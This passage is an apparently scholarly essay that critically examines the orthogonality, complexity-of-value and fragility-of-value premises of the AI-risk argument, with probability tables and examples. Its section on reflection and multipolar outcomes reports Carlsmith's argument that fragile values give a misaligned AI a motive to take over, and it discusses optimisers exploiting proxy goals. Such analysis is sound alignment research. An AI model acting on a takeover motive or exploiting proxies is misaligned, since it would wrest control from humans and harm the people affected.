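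The size of mind space is a weaker reason to believe the thesis. Arbital lists it first, because so large a space should contain minds with almost any goal, but it also says that the same reasoning would seem to imply brilliant minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. A critic in Arbital's comments compared the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. A theorem rules that out, and there might also be a theorem that limits what very capable minds can want. Yudkowsky replied that the argument from size was meant only to weaken the assumption that AIs must all want some particular thing, and that other arguments are needed to settle the matter.

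### Possible goals and common goals

None of these arguments shows how many capable minds have a given goal. Suppose there are a million value systems, ten of them acceptable, and that a billion capable minds hold each of those ten while only one holds each of the others. The orthogonality thesis is true in this space because every value system is held by at least one capable mind, yet 99.99% of the capable minds are acceptable. The thesis would also be true if one mind held each acceptable system and a billion held each of the others, but then almost no capable minds would be acceptable.

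Some critics call the stronger reasoning the "random potshot" version of the argument. It holds that a shot fired blindly into the space of possible minds, with an equal chance of hitting any of them, would almost certainly hit something alien. That conclusion requires a probability measure over possible minds, but the orthogonality thesis describes only which minds are possible.

The name of the thesis makes the two claims easy to confuse, since "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports two small polls about this. In the first, 14 of 16 people answered that the thesis implies no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. Some of them may have meant only that neither logically implies the other. In the second, which reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical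 possibility, although an early comment may have influenced them. The polls are too small to show how common the confusion is, but the essay also cites published work that infers from the thesis that an AI's goals would be essentially arbitrary.

### Whether ability favours acceptable values

The standard argument needs a premise about frequency, namely that capable minds are not much more likely than other minds to have acceptable values. Bayes' rule shows how much "much" can be:

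share of capable minds that are acceptable = share of all minds that are acceptable × (share of acceptable minds that are capable ÷ share of all minds that are capable)

The ratio in brackets measures how strongly ability is associated with acceptable values. If one mind in a million is acceptable, the ratio must be 500,000 for half of the capable minds to be acceptable. A modest link between intelligence and decency would therefore barely change the conclusion. But if high intelligence automatically brought moral motivation, every capable mind would have it, and the ratio would be large enough to overturn the conclusion.

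Humans provide a little evidence that intelligence and morality are linked. The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazism. Werner Heisenberg is the most striking exception. Armstrong, by contrast, lists the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller among scientists who showed genuinely evil behaviour, and he calls the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun amoral. Because these examples all come from one species with one kind of brain, they may show how intelligence affects people who already have human feelings, but not what it would do to a mind without them.

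#### Moral facts that motivate

One way to get a much stronger link is to combine *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone wants, with the view that knowing these facts moves a mind to act on them. The full argument takes four steps:

1. There are moral facts.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would come to know them.
3. Knowing them would motivate it to act accordingly.
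4. This motive would outweigh its other goals.

Armstrong left moral realism aside because philosophers disagree about it and no experiment can settle it. Even if it is true, a brilliant planner might lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts. Bostrom discussed a similar case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational, but Bostrom replied that such a man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is what "intelligence" means in the thesis. Arbital points out that defining intelligence more strictly, to exclude anything with absurd goals, would not make a machine that can enclose a star to collect its energy any less powerful.

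The step from knowledge to motivation is also doubtful. Moral internalists usually hold that someone who sincerely judges an act to be right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. This doesn't conflict with the thesis, because a paperclip maximiser need never make such judgements. The objection requires the stronger claim that moral knowledge motivates every mind that has it. Arbital replies that a paperclip maximiser needs to answer only factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce. It could predict exactly what people will say about right and wrong, and use the predictions to make more paperclips.

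Bostrom's replies are enough to support his thesis, but not the premise about frequency. Some brilliant minds could be morally blind, or have desires that outweigh their moral beliefs, even if most capable minds are moral. Arbital's reply gives the premise more support, though it doesn't show that minds that ignore morality are common. If ignoring morality takes no special defect, there is no obvious reason for such minds to be rare.

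#### Petersen's superethical machine

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues for a link between intelligence and goals without relying on motivating moral facts. He first points out that even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program. It leaves open whether to count staples, a paperclip 20 nanometres long, or one that nobody can ever use because all the paper and all the people have become paperclips. A machine with such a goal would have to learn the details, which means reasoning about what its final goal is. But learning requires a standard of success, and that standard would seem to be the real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The machine adjusts its beliefs, plans and interpretation of the goal until they fit together, and it treats none of them as beyond revision.

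A mind can be coherent without being good. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He therefore adds an argument about personal identity. Since software can be copied and split, he argues, an artificial mind would see no sharp line between its own future self and a separate successor that carries on its goals. It would want those successors to serve its goals, and it would see that its makers had likewise built it to serve theirs. A machine built to make paperclips, for example, would see that its makers wanted paperclips that hold paper together. The makers' goals have no sharp boundary with other people's goals either, and Petersen thinks a machine that tries to fit everyone's goals together is already reasoning ethically.

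The step from successors back to makers is doubtful. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to make its successors want paperclips, because more paperclips will result, but it has no such reason to adopt its makers' purposes. A woman may know that her parents had her so that someone would take over the farm, and still want to be a dentist. Petersen could answer that a mind with a vague goal has nowhere better to look for the details than its makers' purposes. This is plausible for a machine that is still working out what its instructions mean.

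Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify in full, such as maximising the number of objects with a certain alloy, shape and size. This exception is large for a claim about mind space, because the measure 2^-K(U) gives most of the weight to goals with short descriptions. His argument also depends on who made the mind, since a machine built by a species that loved cruelty would learn the details of its goal from that species.

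#### Reflection and convergence

Perhaps minds that think long enough come to want the same things, even if they start with different goals. The standard reply is that an agent has reason to protect the goals it already has. In Arbital's example, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it, because he does not want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse a pill that made it kind.

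Bostrom listed exceptions to this rule. An agent might change its goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or because it had always wanted to become, say, compassionate. It might also discard part of its utility function if storing that part took more resources than it was worth. These changes need not lead towards acceptable values, and an agent trying to save storage would have the most reason to discard values that take a lot of space to describe.

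Armstrong considered a stronger claim, that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a small set of goals. If this were true, designers who knew about the effect and tried to prevent it would still fail, whatever goal they wanted to give it. He also asked why anyone who thinks designers will miss their target should expect the resulting goals to converge, since accidents could just as well lead to many different goals.

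*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong refutes only the claim that intelligent minds must converge on similar goals. They could still have a strong tendency to do so, as human motives are similar but not identical. Intelligence and motivation might be linked, for example, because modelling social life well requires some real sense of responsibility. Gandhi's pill doesn't rule this out, since it concerns a mind that already has settled goals and can foresee the effects of changing them. The process that makes a mind capable might shape its goals before then.

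If orthogonality fails, though, the result might be worse for us. According to Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that only some goals can be stable in powerful minds, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them. In the comments, he suggested that a system with complex goals may have to do slightly more work than one with simple goals, but he thought such losses could be too small to matter much. In his rough model of a race between two projects, where productivity typically varies by a factor of two, a 5% handicap lowers a project's chance of winning from 50% to about 48%.

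### Whether minds have goals that can be swapped

The premise about frequency is easiest to defend if a mind's goal is a separate part. Joe Carlsmith has described a picture in which an AI has a "goal-achieving engine" and a "goal slot". When the contents of the slot change, the same engine goes to work on the new goal. Suppose that the engine takes E bits to describe and the goal takes K(U). If minds get weight according to the length of their descriptions, the whole mind has weight

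2^-(E + K(U)) = 2^-E × 2^-K(U)

The factor 2^-E is the same for every goal, so it cancels when we compare the shares of different goals. Restricting the space to capable minds of this kind would therefore not favour acceptable values, or any others, as long as an agent can pursue the goals.

Beren (2023) explains in *Orthogonality is expensive* that this picture comes from designs with three separate parts. A *world model* predicts the consequences of actions, a *reward function* scores them, and a *planner* picks the plan with the best score. Engineers can replace the reward function without changing the other parts. But planning every step from scratch takes a lot of computation, so they often train capable systems to go straight from situations to actions instead. A robot with a map can deliver to a new address, while one that has learned only the turns to a single address cannot. The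 second robot needs less computation because it does not store its knowledge of the streets separately from its destination.

A mind with a fully swappable goal also has to store information that is useless for its present goal but might be useful for another. Beren concludes that fully swappable goals are one extreme of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, and that neither people nor powerful deep learning systems are at that extreme. He thinks we should not expect such goals by default.

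In the comments on *orthogonality is expensive*, a summary of Beren's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that Bostrom's thesis never required separate parts. It requires only that for any goal there is some possible agent that pursues it, and a designer could build a different agent for each goal. Another reader replied that this is trivially true and does not make all goals equally likely. Both readers are right. Beren's point doesn't refute the thesis, but it undermines the calculation in which the engine cancels. If each goal needs its own engine, E depends on U, and goals that go with simpler engines get more weight. Nobody knows whether those goals are closer to ours.

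Belrose and Pope go further and question whether a mind has a true goal underneath its behaviour. They call the belief that it does *goal realism*. Their own view, *goal reductionism*, is that talk of goals is a way of describing patterns in what a system does. This resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well. They imagine a hospital planner in which one program proposes plans for an operation and another picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that, given enough proposals, the planner would pick something absurd, such as having the staff clean the surgical room constantly and never operate. The objective written into the system is to avoid lawsuits, but that objective is a poor guide to what the system would do.

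Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but nearly all the small black dots in its pond are flies, so it is unclear whether the frog is trying to catch flies or black dots. A goal realist has to say that one answer is correct. Belrose and Pope think real goals are not so precise. For minds like the frog's, "almost all minds value X" may be neither definitely true nor definitely false, because several value systems fit what the mind does equally well.

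The claim can hold despite some vagueness of this kind. If every value system that fits a mind's behaviour lies outside A, the mind is repugnant however one describes it. If only some of them do, the behaviour doesn't settle whether the mind is repugnant. More observation may settle it, because Belrose and Pope accept that two agents with different goals must behave differently in some possible situation. But the agent may have enormous power in that situation, and a mind made of habits that suit ordinary circumstances may have no settled way of acting there.

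Minds with no coherent goals are a bigger problem. Suppose they make up 90% of capable minds, and nearly all the rest are repugnant. Then only about a tenth of capable minds are repugnant, because a mind with no value system to fulfil is neither acceptable nor repugnant. Defenders could restrict the claim to minds with goals, or restate it in terms of what capable minds would do if they had the power to reshape the world. The restated claim covers every mind that would act in some definite way, but the share of possible goals that are repugnant no longer shows whether it is true. One would have to know how the possible ways of behaving are distributed among capable minds.

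## Complexity of value, and why it does not make the target small by itself

Even if capable minds can want anything at all, the share of them that people would find repugnant depends on how many of the things they might want are acceptable, and so on what human values are like. Premise 3 of the standard argument is that these values are complex, but complexity alone does not make acceptable values rare.

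The premise is that V, a full statement of what humans value, has a large Kolmogorov complexity K(V), which means that even the shortest program that specifies V is long. Many human choices do have a short explanation. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* gives the example of the desire to survive, which explains innumerable things people do. But people want more than survival, and the premise is that a lot of separate information remains to be specified after every such explanation has been used.

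Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry by Yudkowsky and others, restates this as a claim about programming. If the thesis is true, and someone has to write an AI's goals in advance without the AI learning anything further by observing humans, those goals must contain a large amount of data. An AI with a simple goal will not do acceptably right things. This goes beyond the orthogonality thesis. If a machine that pursued the good needed little more code than one that made diamonds, paperclip maximisers would still be possible but might be easy to avoid.

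Arbital contrasts value with the search for truth, which seems to have a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could find fruit and spot poisonous snakes, and their descendants worked out general relativity. A mind that answers many factual questions well has probably acquired this core and will do well on new ones. If value has no such core, a mind could give good answers to a varied set of moral questions and fail on the next one.

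### One good or many

The usual evidence for the complexity of value begins with the American philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, fairness, freedom, achievement, adventure and a good reputation. Arbital's basic case is that the list has more than one entry, and that many entries probably have no short definition that separates their valuable forms from their worthless ones.

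The list might be shorter if some goods are only means to others. For example, people may want freedom only because it makes them happy. Arbital's test is to look for a better means to the same end. A weak agent that cared only about happiness might give people a little more freedom to make them a little happier. A powerful one could do better by making many brains and setting each to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. People who think this outcome lacks something want freedom for more than its effect on happiness. The test doesn't work on people who think nothing is missing, as a convinced hedonist may.

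Attempts to reduce all value to a single principle have a poor record. Jeremy Bentham proposed pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the compression of sensory information. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky wrote that when people first hear of the problem of making a superintelligence turn out well, they often propose a simple design that they think would be enough.

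Arbital describes a conversation in which a programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The programmer explains that the person's relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the programmer's answers contains something the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones. Because the conversation is invented, it illustrates the thesis but is not evidence for it.

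Arbital also argues that because most strings have no short description, we should expect in advance that human values have none either. But this assumes that human values resemble a typical string, and many things that people study do not. For example, a few laws and some starting conditions can generate a long table of the planets' positions over a century. Whether human values are more like that table or a random string depends on where they came from.

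Evolution gives the best reason to expect many separate values. Natural selection produced separate drives, such as hunger, affection and curiosity, each of which helped in the ancestral environment. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* explains why selection could not have produced creatures with the single goal of spreading their genes. No creature had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and biologists have only recently begun to understand the full range of causes of reproductive success. An animal without that knowledge could not have pursued the goal well. As the LessWrong Wiki points out, these drives keep working whether or not they still serve reproduction, and there is no reason to expect them to reduce to one another.

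### Would the complexity survive reflection?

The acceptable set depends on what people would value after adequate thought, and they might not endorse every drive they have. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, accepts that people's apparent values are complex but thinks that much of the complexity could be mere behaviour. Someone with Tourette's syndrome may curse at random without valuing cursing, and some people get addicted to gambling more easily than others, but this difference doesn't matter morally. According to the LessWrong Wiki, the morally relevant values might form a smaller and more manageable subset.

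Dai applied the doubt even to boredom, one of Yudkowsky's main examples of a value that a good future needs. People get bored, but Dai saw no clear reason to turn that emotion into a preference about the future. On examination, Dai's dislike of a world where everything is easy seemed to come mostly from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, which is a poor basis for deciding what to do with the universe.

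Other contributors to the discussion answered that holding some values leads people to keep them. A person who loves variety or particular people will reflect in ways that preserve those attachments. One reply was that false beliefs also persist in this way, which is no reason to keep them. A person may end up with more values if they start by guarding against oversimplification than if they start with a strong feeling that morality must be simple.

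A value may also seem less trustworthy once we know that it spread because it helped our ancestors reproduce. Philosophers call this reasoning evolutionary debunking, and *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what it means for aligning AI systems with values.

Another answer to Dai was that the supposedly simple theories aren't simple. A utilitarian who wants to maximise pleasure must decide whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, and whether a program feels ten times as much pleasure when it stores a number ten times as large. The utilitarian must also choose between total and average pleasure and decide how to compare infinite worlds. Dai replied that these choices make all values complex, but don't show that human values are much more complex than a pleasure maximiser's. If Dai is right, a measure that favours short descriptions disadvantages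 human values less than the contrast with "just maximise pleasure" suggests.

A reader of one of Dai's posts connected the complexity of value to moral realism. If value depends on human psychology, it can be just as complicated, but if it is a fundamental fact about the world, the usual preference for simple theories is a reason to expect it to be simple. The reader cited a survey in which 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7% towards its denial, although another reader found a closer split, 42.5% to 38.2%, among specialists in metaethics. Realism alone would not make the acceptable set simple, because that set depends on human judgement, and people might fail to find the moral facts even after reflection.

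None of this makes it likely that human values are simple. Most people would object to losing nearly anything on Frankena's list, and nobody has shown that thinking longer would change their minds. But the evidence for premise 3 is much better for the values people have now than for the values they would keep if they thought longer.

### Complex values and simple futures

Even if human values are as complex as Yudkowsky thinks, the best future by those values might not be complex. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Dai imagines an alien with every human value and one more, a wish to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel pleasure and do nothing else. The alien thinks this is worth orders of magnitude more than all its other goals. While it lacks the means to do this, it behaves much like a person. If it gives its values to a superintelligence, the superintelligence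 fills the universe with orgasmium, even though those values are at least as complex as ours.

Dai suspects that something similar could be true of people, because most human desires don't grow with the resources available. A person wants some friends and some adventures, and doesn't need a galaxy's worth of matter to have them. Perhaps only a few values could use a whole universe.

Suppose that one planet is enough to satisfy nineteen human values completely, each worth one point, and that a twentieth yields one point for every planet devoted to it. With a billion planets, an agent that cared only about the twentieth value would lose at most nineteen points in a billion. This assumes that the values are added together. If they are multiplied, a missing value reduces the total to zero, and the same agent would produce a worthless future. Dai also notes that a value that doesn't grow with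 resources still has to be included in the specification if it multiplies one that does.

In the additive case, a value system much simpler than V would belong to the acceptable set. This matters a good deal under the measure that gives a utility function U the weight 2^-K(U), because a set weighs at least as much as its simplest member:

weight of A ≥ 2^-K(U), for every U in A

A large K(V) therefore doesn't guarantee that the weight of A is small. For the weight to be small, every member of A would have to be complex, including rough approximations that leave out most of what people care about.

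### A hundred yes-or-no features

LessWrong Wiki draws the usual inference directly. Since human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, "a random AGI is highly unlikely to maximize" them, where an AGI is an AI with general intelligence. If "random" refers to a simple measure, this is true of V itself, by the inequality from Hutter. But a future can have substantial worth without being the best possible one, so the share that the argument needs is that of the whole acceptable set:

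share of A = sum, over all value systems U in A, of the weight of U

Many possibilities can each have a tiny weight and still have a large total weight. Recording the exact positions of the pebbles on a beach, or of the parts in a watch, would take a lot of data. Almost any other arrangement of the pebbles would make an equally good beach, but almost any other arrangement of the watch parts would fail to tell the time.

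Suppose that value has 100 yes-or-no features, and that a value system drawn at random gets each one right with probability 1/2, independently. There are 2^100 combinations, each with a share of 2^-100, and one of them matches human values exactly. If the human answers follow no pattern, writing them down takes about 100 bits. The share of A depends on how many features must be right for a future to have substantial worth.

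| Features that must be right | Acceptable combinations | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1 | about 8 in 10^31 |
| Any 90 | about 1.9 × 10^13 | about 1.5 in 10^17 |
| Any 80 | about 7.1 × 10^20 | about 6 in 10^10 |
| Any 70 | about 5.0 × 10^25 | about 4 in 100,000 |
| Any 60 | about 3.6 × 10^28 | about 2.8% |
| Any 50 | about 6.8 × 10^29 | about 54% |

The description of human values is the same length in every row. The share can also depend on which features are right. If ten particular features must be right and the other ninety make no difference, the share is 2^-10, or about one in a thousand.

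A simple target can be just as small. If humans wanted the answer "no" to each of 100 yes-or-no questions, a very short program could print their values, but only one of the 2^100 possible combinations of answers would match. A set can also be large even if it has no simple description. If a coin toss decided whether each of a million value systems was acceptable, recording the results would take about a million bits, yet about half of the systems would be acceptable.

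Complexity shrinks the target drastically when the standard is higher than chance would usually meet. With 1,000 features instead of 100, the share that gets at least 60% of them right falls from 2.8% to about one in seven billion. If getting half of them right is enough, the share with 1,000 features is about 51%, hardly different from the share with 100.

A defender of the argument can also object that a probability of 1/2 is much too high. A random value system might have nothing to do with friendship or beauty, just as Bostrom's counter of sand grains cares about neither, and a feature that takes many bits to define would rarely turn up by accident. Suppose the probability is 1% for each feature. Then only about 6 in 10^72 value systems would get at least 50 of the 100 right. This is a good objection, because it means that acceptable values could be extremely rare even if people would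 tolerate many errors. The argument may therefore need a much weaker form of fragility than "every feature must be right", but it still needs some form. If any single feature were enough for substantial worth, 63% of value systems would qualify even with a 1% probability for each feature.

Arbital avoids the gap by including fragility in the case for its complexity thesis. That thesis would follow from three propositions together: value consists of many independent facts, no simple principle generates them, and small errors in the specification destroy most of the value. Anyone who starts from this version of complexity has already assumed premise 4.

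### When the features go together

The calculation multiplied probabilities, which is correct only if the features are independent. In real minds, many of the features would surely be linked. For example, a creature that cares about its friends is probably more likely than others to care about fairness.

In an extreme case, the 100 features fall into ten groups of ten, and the features in each group are either all right or all wrong. Each feature still has a probability of 1/2 of being right, but getting all 100 right now takes only ten lucky events, so one value system in 1,024 does it. About 38% get at least 60 features right, and about 5.5% get at least 80, compared with 6 in 10^10 that get at least 80 when the features are independent.

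Weaker links between features can matter almost as much. Suppose that 1% of minds come from a process that gets each feature right 90% of the time, while the other 99% have a 50% chance of getting each one right. Across all minds, each feature is right 50.4% of the time, so someone who checked the features one at a time would see almost no difference from chance. Yet about 1% of minds, nearly all of them from the unusual process, get at least 80 features right. That is about 18 million times the share expected if the features were independent.

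Links between features can also make acceptable values less likely. Suppose every mind gets exactly one feature right in each of 50 pairs, perhaps because the two make competing demands. Every mind then gets 50 of the 100 features right, so all minds are acceptable if 50 is enough, but none are if they need 51.

Helpful links between features need an explanation. If the human answers follow no pattern, a rule that makes a whole group right or wrong together has to contain information about those answers. In the example with ten groups, the rule allows only the human answers for a group or their opposites, which fixes nine of the group's ten bits. Over all the groups, it contains about 90 of the 100 bits needed to describe human values. A simple measure chosen without regard to humans wouldn't contain that information. A history that resembles ours could, which is why Bostrom expected evolved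 aliens to share some human concerns. Alternatively, the answers might have a common cause that can be described briefly, in which case human values are less complex than they appear.

### Descriptions that point at people

The phrase "whatever these people would want on reflection" has 46 characters. If a program of about that length could express the same idea, human values would have a short description, and premise 3 would be false.

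Arbital's thesis leaves room for something like this. It rules out only a simple, "non-meta" solution, meaning a fixed goal that a programmer writes in directly. In the comments, Yudkowsky explains that "meta" solutions add a level of indirection. Examples include an AI that notices ambiguities and asks about them, and coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* likewise recommends learning human values in detail and using them as the basis for further reflection. So someone can believe that any direct list of human values would be very long and still hope to write a short instruction for finding them.

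An instruction of this sort is short in the way that a note reading "the recipe is in the drawer" is short. The note works because someone has already written the recipe. If D is a record of the people in question, and K(V | D) is the length of the shortest program that produces V when given D, then, up to a small correction,

K(V) ≤ K(D) + K(V | D)

An indirect specification could make K(V | D) small while K(V) stays large, because most of the information is in the people.

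The phrase also relies on a listener who already knows what its words mean. "These people" is clear to someone in the room, but a program that has only a physical description of the world needs a rule for which arrangements of matter count as people, and whether to include infants, the dead and those not yet born. "Want" could refer to what people choose, what they ask for or what they approve of, and these may all differ for a gambling addict. "On reflection" requires a procedure that specifies how long people think, what they learn and what happens when they end up disagreeing. Arbital adds that nobody knows a simple rule for deriving people's true values from observations of them.

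These complications would lengthen the specification, but it might still be far shorter than a list of everything people care about. A rule for identifying what people want need not mention friendship or beauty, just as a rule for reading handwriting need not include the text of any handwritten note. Nobody has completed such a rule, so we can only guess how long it would be.

Arbital also considers a program that contains no record of people. It is a hypothetical Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, that could pick out human values by replaying evolution, creating a hundred billion intelligent species and keeping one that turned out fairly similar to us. In Arbital's example the machine might have about 100 states. With two symbols, its table of instructions would fit in 2,000 bits, and the number identifying the species to keep would add about 37 more. K ignores running time, so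 by the strict definition human values would not be very complex. Arbital sets the machine aside because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard vast numbers of beings whose lives matter. This is reasonable for a claim about building AI, but the claim then depends on which methods are practical and acceptable, as well as on program length.

A simple goal can also be hard to write down. One commenter on Arbital's page imagined that every human was certain of wanting only as much diamond as possible. The commenter argued that even then, we would not soon be ready to commit irrevocably to a particular specification of that goal.

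A goal that successfully points at people's considered wishes belongs to the acceptable set, so it adds weight to the share. Slightly different goals may or may not belong. "Whatever these people ask for" could lead to a future that is worse than the best one but still good, or to one that nobody would want after seeing it. "Whatever these ants would want" is almost as short and presumably much worse for us. The length of an instruction does not determine how wrong it can go before the result loses its value, just as the length of a list does not determine how many items could be missing. Premise 3 therefore makes A small only when combined with premise 4, the claim that a strongly optimised future has almost no room for such errors.

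## Fragility of value: when a small error loses everything

Premise 4, the fragility of value, takes its name from Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, reprinted in Read the Sequences, an online collection of his essays. He wrote that a future will hold "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail.

His main example is a mind that has nearly every human value but never gets bored. It works out the best single experience it can have and then replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach.

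Yudkowsky argues that intelligence alone wouldn't prevent this, because trying new things becomes less useful as an agent learns which option is best. The agent faces a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because it can learn from each trial but uses time it could have spent on the best option found so far. A diner who will eat out ten thousand times and cares only about taste should sample restaurants for a while and then go to the favourite every night. Usefulness therefore explains a kind of curiosity that fades with learning, but not the desire for novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky thought was a quirk of human evolution.

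Yudkowsky gave two more examples of a single missing value. One mind knows which feelings people enjoy most, but not that the feelings should be about something real. It feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but it has done neither. The other mind cares about everything people care about except experience itself, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. He was unsure whether this last mind is possible, because consciousness still confused him.

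Elsewhere he compared value to a phone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach a person who is 90% similar to the one they wanted. The comparison implies that any error loses everything, but in *Value is Fragile* he claimed only that any one of several possible losses would destroy all value, and allowed that others would not.

### Reflection, divergence and many agents

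The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates several claims that people tend to run together when they call value fragile:

- *Value fragility.* If the values that two agents hold on reflection differ slightly, a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will be worth little by the other's.
- *Extremely non-convergent reflection.* If two agents differ slightly in their present desires and convictions, the values they would endorse on reflection will also differ at least somewhat.
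- *Real-world divergence.* If two agents differ slightly in their present desires and convictions, a future optimised very intensely for what one would value on reflection will be worth little by what the other would value on reflection.
- *Multipolar value fragility.* If many agents share power over the future and none has exactly your values, the future they produce by intense optimisation will still be worth very little to you.

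The first two claims together imply the third, but either could be true without the other. People who start out with different convictions might reach the same values after enough thought, even if a slight departure from those values would be disastrous. Or they might end up with slightly different values and be happy to live in one another's futures. These definitions leave open whether other people's values count as misses.

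There are two simple reasons to believe the multipolar claim. Sophisticated agents might bargain until they act like one agent with a compromise goal, which would be no closer to your values than their original goals were. Or they might divide up the universe, so that one fills its share with staples and another with thumbtacks. Carlsmith reports that many people still expect a balance of power to protect something of value. He takes the intuition seriously but hasn't found a convincing account of how this would work. The claim is about cases where none of the agents shares your values, so the account can't rely on one that happens to.

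Carlsmith also points out that fragility can give an AI a motive to take over. If people stay in charge and optimise hard for human values, an AI with slightly different values may find the result nearly worthless. This motive matters most when a takeover would be difficult or risky, because if it were easy, the AI might attempt it even if a world under human control already gave it 99% of what it wanted.

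### Agreement in ordinary cases

Goals that differ slightly usually lead to the same ordinary choices. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it. Researchers have distinguished several ways this can happen. Most arguments for fragility rely on *extremal Goodhart*, in which two quantities rise and fall together in ordinary cases but not in the extreme cases that a powerful optimiser seeks out.

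For example, suppose a dose x of some medicine has a benefit of x − x²/100. As the dose rises from 0 to 10, the benefit rises almost in step, from 0 to 9, so "increase the dose" looks like a good goal to someone who has only seen doses in that range. The benefit peaks at 25, when the dose is 50. At a dose of 100 it is back to zero, and at 1,000 it is −9,000. The goal worked well over the range that had been checked, but an agent able to give larger doses went outside that range.

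Fragility requires the relationship between a proxy and true value to change at the extremes. An imperfect correlation isn't enough. Suppose the two follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9 throughout, including at the extremes. An option six standard deviations above average on the proxy will then be, on average, 5.4 standard deviations above average in value. Picking by the proxy is worse than picking by value, but a more powerful search still leads to better results.

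The wiki page *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, compares two kinds of utilitarian. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering. Both would support anaesthetics and famine relief, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would be satisfied with an empty one.

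The loss in this example goes only one way, though. A classical utilitarian would find the empty universe worthless, but a negative utilitarian would have no complaint about a universe of pure bliss, because it contains no suffering. The distance between two value systems is the same in both directions, but the loss when one is optimized instead of the other need not be.

### Ten goods and a budget

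Whether an omission destroys all value depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose an optimiser has a budget of 100 to divide among ten goods that people value equally. The best division gives each good 10. An optimiser that ignores the tenth good gives the other nine about 11.1 each and the tenth nothing.

If the value of the result is the product of the ten amounts, it falls from 10 billion to zero. If it is the sum of their square roots, it falls from 31.6 to 30.0, a loss of about 5%. The error and the optimiser's power are the same in both cases.

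The optimiser might also care about the tenth good, but too little. Let w be the weight it gives that good, where 1 is correct. With the product, it maximises

x₁ × x₂ × … × x₉ × x₁₀^w

and with the sum, it maximises

√x₁ + √x₂ + … + √x₉ + w√x₁₀

People judge the outcome by the correct formula, with w equal to 1. The table shows how much of the best possible value remains.

| Weight on the tenth good | Value is a product | Value is a sum of square roots |
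|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 100% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 84% | 98.8% |
| 1/10 | 26% | 95.9% |
| 0 (ignored) | 0% | 94.9% |

Even when value is a product, halving one weight reduces the total by only about a sixth. When value is a sum of square roots, a large error can still leave a substantial part of the value. An optimiser that gave weight to only one of the ten goods and spent the whole budget on it would achieve 10 out of 31.6, or nearly a third of the best result.

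Multiplying values makes sense when goods are worth nothing without one another, like a car's engine and wheels. Some human values seem to work this way. It is hard to see what beauty or friendship would add if nobody were conscious, which is why Yudkowsky's example of a mind without experience is his most persuasive. Other values seem to add up instead. A world without music would be poorer, but few people would call it worthless. If one essential good multiplies the sum of nine others, an optimiser that leaves out one of the ten at random will destroy all value one time in ten. This fits Yudkowsky's view that only some single losses are fatal.

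### When neglect has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about optimisers whose goals omit something people care about. In their model, a robot changes a world that has L attributes people care about, such as health, leisure and clean air. Human utility U increases with each attribute. The robot's proxy goal increases with each attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L of them.

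A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute, so once resources run out, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. Every attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps increasing its proxy until it reaches the highest possible value, or forever if the proxy can grow without limit.

The theorem has two conditions:

1. For every level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
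2. At least one unmentioned attribute has a sufficiently low floor. How low depends on u and on the proxy.

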